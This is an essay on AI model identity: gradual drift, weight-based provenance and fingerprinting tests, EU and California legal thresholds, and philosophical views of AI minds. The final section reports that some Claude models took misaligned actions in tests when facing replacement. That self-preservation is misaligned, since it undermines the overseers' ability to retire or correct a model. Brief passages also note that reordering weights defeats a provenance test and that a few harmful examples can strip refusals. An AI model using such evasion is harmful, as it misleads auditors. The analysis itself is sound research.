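If a developer changes a model's weights after an audit, people will ask whether it is still the same model. Its name is a poor guide. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that online catalogues routinely list one set of weights under several names, such as a dated version and an alias ending in "latest". The developer can also switch the alias to new weights later.

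People who call two models the same may mean that they have identical weights, compute the same function, share a training lineage or behave similarly. The table applies these four criteria to five cases. It compares the first three cases with the original model, the averaged model with either of the fine-tuned models it was made from, and the independently trained models with each other.

| Case | Identical weights | Identical function | Shared lineage | Similar behaviour |
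|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with its neurons reordered | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy rounded to 4 bits | No | No | Yes | Usually |
| Light fine-tune | No | No | Yes | On most tasks |
| Average of two fine-tunes | No | No | Yes | On most tasks |
| Two independently trained models with a low-barrier path after alignment | No | No | No | On some measures |

Under the strictest criterion, identical weights, all five pairs count as different models. If the criterion is identical function, only the reordered copy counts as the same model as its original, and that match is exact only in theory. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that reordering may slightly change the results in BF16, a 16-bit number format.

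If shared lineage is the criterion, the two sets of weights in each of the first four pairs count as the same model, however much the behaviour has changed. This criterion is harder to apply when a model has unrelated parents. If someone aligns two independently trained models, A and B, and averages them to make C, then C shares a lineage with both A and B, but A and B share none with each other.

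Independently trained models could count as the same model only if they behave similarly, and whether they do depends on how behaviour is measured. Two such models can have nearly equal loss and still refuse different harmful prompts. A path between their weights along which loss rises little is also weak evidence that they behave alike.

### The problem of gradual change

Suppose two versions of a chatbot count as the same model if their refusal rates on harmful requests differ by at most five percentage points. The first version refuses 98% of these requests, and each of 20 updates lowers the rate by three points. Every version then counts as the same model as the one before it, but the last refuses 38%, so it doesn't count as the same model as the first.

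Identity is transitive: if A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. "Within tolerance of" is not transitive, because small differences add up, so it cannot be an identity relation. Changing the measure or tightening the tolerance only changes how many steps it takes for the differences to exceed the tolerance. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap.

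Counting two models as the same whenever a chain of small steps connects them would make the relation transitive, but it would also make a trained chatbot the same model as a network of the same architecture with random weights. A network's output probabilities change continuously with its weights, so one can divide the straight line between any two weight vectors into steps so short that each changes the outputs by less than the tolerance. Requiring low loss at every step would exclude the random network, but the chain could still follow a curved path from a BERT model that matches words to one that uses syntax.

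A better reply is to fix a reference model and compare every later version with it. In the chatbot example, the second update brings the refusal rate to 92%, six points below the first version, so the updated version no longer counts as the same model. A fixed reference also suits KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two models. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats in one direction and 0.37 in the other.

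Two versions that are both close to a reference still aren't necessarily the same model. If the reference refuses 90% of requests, versions that refuse 94% and 86% both count as close, although they differ from each other by eight points. The drift also returns if the developer makes each new release the reference for the next.

The other reply is to accept that sameness comes in degrees. The philosopher Derek Parfit took a similar view of people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He distinguished psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as memories and intentions, from psychological continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 80 may be continuous with the girl she was at eight but only weakly connected to her. For models, lineage is rather like continuity, and similarity of behaviour is rather like connectedness.

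For an auditor, the degree of similarity between two models matters more than their lineage, because a long lineage can link a safe model to an unsafe one. The auditor still has to decide when to repeat a test, but that depends on how much risk to accept and doesn't require finding the exact moment when one model became another.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A model's weights preserve a surprising amount of evidence about its lineage. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. They count such models as independent even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

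One way to test whether a model was fine-tuned from another is to compare the order of their neurons. A layer's neurons start with random weights, and ordinary training treats them all alike, so they were equally likely to end up in any order. Suppose a layer has four neurons. In a fine-tuned copy, each neuron probably still resembles the one in the same position in the original. In an unrelated model, the best match is equally likely to follow any of the 24 possible orders, so all four neurons would line up by chance only about 4% of the time. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so a full match by chance is practically impossible.

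The simplest version of the test has three steps:

1. Make 99 copies of one model, each with its units in a random order.
2. Measure the distance from each copy, and from the unshuffled model, to the other model.
3. Rank the 100 distances.

If the two models are independent, the unshuffled model is equally likely to take any rank, so it comes closest 1% of the time. This gives an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this good by chance, regardless of what data the models trained on. A cut-off of 1% wrongly reports a link for 1% of independent pairs. A faster version pairs up the most similar units and checks how well the pairing preserves their order, which allows much smaller p-values.

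Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. They identified all 69 related pairs, and the faster version of the tests gave p-values of practically zero. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

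Similar outputs were a much worse guide to whether one model descended from another. Meta's first Llama 7B started from separate random weights, yet its next-token probabilities were closer to Llama 2's than those of any of four models fine-tuned from Llama 2. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2 and OPT, which OpenAI and Meta trained separately on overlapping collections of web text. Using a fingerprint (a compact set of measurements for recognising related models) based on output tokens, it found a similarity of 0.40 between the two, the same as between a typical fine-tune and its parent.

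Shuffling a model's units after fine-tuning defeats the neuron-order test without changing the function the model computes. Aligning two unrelated models, A and B, would probably make the test wrongly indicate shared training, because alignment puts B's units in the order that best matches A's.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to work even when a model's units have been reordered. A gated feed-forward network has two branches and multiplies their outputs unit by unit. The test pairs the two models' units by their activity in one branch, pairs them again by their activity in the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Any reordering that preserves the function has to reorder both branches in the same way, so related models still produce matching pairings.

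This test has no exact error rate because nobody can list every change to the weights that preserves the output. In practice its scores behaved like p-values, spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 independent pairs and close to zero for all the related ones. The test also gave no strong signal at most of the checkpoints of two OLMo models trained on the same data from different random weights. The four scores ranged from 0.027 to 0.81, and a score as low as 0.027 should appear by chance in about one of every 37 such comparisons.

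The same test can compare individual layers. Zhu and colleagues used it to find which layers of Llama 3.1-8B each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B came from. They also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares some weights with Mistral-7B but not others, so a model can descend partly from another. A larger model can also descend from a smaller one. *FNF* (2026) describes how the developers of SOLAR-10.7B took Mistral-7B's weights and expanded the model from 32 layers to 48. These two models have different numbers of weights, so their weights cannot be identical.

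Other fingerprints use quantities that reordering cannot change. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) multiplies pairs of attention matrices and records the singular values of the products, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. These values do not depend on the order or scale of the units inside the attention layers.

These fingerprints have less certain error rates. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) tested another fingerprint on 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, it detected 90% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged four of the unrelated ones (4.4%). That rate may be too high for searching a large collection. If one model in 100 descended from the source model, only about 17% of the flagged models would be true descendants.

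An outsider who can only send prompts to a model has to infer from its behaviour whether it is related to another model. *Stemma* (2026) counts two deployed models as related if their underlying models are identical or if one derives from the other, even if their settings differ. With 3,000 prompts per model, the method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) found 80% to 90% of the real links, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real. With more prompts, it found more links, but a larger share of them were false because a larger sample also picks up faint similarities between unrelated models. *SELF* (2025) demonstrates that some fingerprints can show a false lineage if the person claiming ownership chooses the test inputs.

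### How the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, so regulators need to know when a modified model has a new provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its interpretation, which does not bind the courts.

The Commission acknowledges that techniques such as rounding and merging make it hard to say where one model ends, and it chooses a broad definition. Under it, a model begins with the start of its large pre-training run and remains the same model whatever its provider later does to it. This is close to the lineage criterion. If one provider made the first four cases in the table, they would all be versions of one model, while two separate pre-training runs would produce two models.

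The broad definition does not let a provider rely on old safety tests. The Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, to assess that risk throughout the model's life. Gradual change by the original provider therefore causes little difficulty.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

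According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold. A company whose changes exceed it must document only those changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company, as its new provider, must also assess and reduce that risk.

The computation used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a weak guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. Training a chat model on a few harmful examples can remove most of its refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes risk, so it could in principle cover such a case, but the modification would fall below the one-third threshold.

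The threshold also leaves room for gradual change. If three companies in turn each used 30% of the first model's training computation, none would cross the line, although their combined total would be 90%. The guidelines' passage on modifiers has no rule for adding up such changes. It also matters who does the training. Llemma's extra 37.5% would be above a third if one outside group had done it all, but Meta, which developed Llama 2, did most of it when it made Code Llama, the model from which Llemma descends. (Llama 2 7B is probably too small for these rules anyway.)

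The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. It therefore covers a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

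The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report. Smaller developers of such models must also publish reports, but the law doesn't require them to explain how they decide. The California Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but this phrase is not among them.

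An advantage of letting developers choose the criterion is that they can base it on behaviour instead of computation. But the law does not specify which earlier version a developer should compare an update with. A developer that compared each update only with the previous one could change its model a great deal without ever reporting a substantial modification. Comparing each update with the version in the last transparency report would prevent this.

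### Weights, conversations and characters

Philosophers ask a related question about which part of an AI system, if any, could be a single mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defines a model as "the abstract function defined by a given architecture and weight matrix". A reordered copy would presumably be the same model if "function" means only the relation between inputs and outputs.

The paper gives reasons to doubt that a model in this sense is a good candidate for a mind. A model is an abstract object that does not have to be running anywhere, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires seems to explain it. Hardware is no better a candidate, because no single piece of it corresponds neatly to one conversation.

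On the virtual-instance view, the candidate mind is one model's activity in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Identical weights would then support as many candidate minds as there are conversations. The view is harder to defend when a service switches between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through a chat, because it implies that the user has been talking to more than one mind. *Where is the Mind?* also discusses the more sceptical position that the lasting partner in a conversation is a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

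Others use character to decide whether two sets of weights are the same model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses research that distinguishes six possible boundaries for an AI self: the weights, a running instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and a model together with its surrounding software. The researchers tested whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so changes their behaviour. The paper questions whether a character should be located in patterns of internal activity, because ordinary people who recognise an AI are not thinking of such patterns. As its subtitle suggests, one can recognise a character without identifying the same individual again, just as a listener can recognise a composer's style in an unfamiliar piece.

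The paper also describes an account that treats AI systems as artefacts and defines their identity by how far people can trust them to meet certain operational commitments in each context. Two systems of the same technical kind are the same if people can trust them equally in each context to meet those commitments, even if their physical make-up differs. A rounded copy could then be the same system as the original, but the copy of Llama-3.2-3B that complied with fewer jailbreak prompts after rounding might not be. Exact equality is transitive, so the definition avoids the problem of gradual change. But an auditor can only measure trustworthiness approximately, and the problem returns if "equal" means "equal to within the error of the test".

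In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of later models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. Its reasons include users who value the "unique character" of a particular model, research on past models and, most speculatively, the welfare of the models themselves. It also mentions a safety risk, since some Claude models have taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement.

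*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. Anthropic interviewed the model before retiring it, and one of its replies expressed the hope that its "spark" would endure in future models. Those models will have different weights, so the hope makes sense only if the "spark" is a character or a lineage. The reply is weak evidence for either view of identity because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the context of an interview can bias a model's answers.

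Keeping the weights is a sensible precaution under most of these views. The exact weights determine the function, and anyone who also keeps the original software and instructions can reproduce the behaviour that users recognised as the model's character. On the virtual-instance view, however, a stored file only lets someone start new conversations, and the instances in finished conversations are gone.
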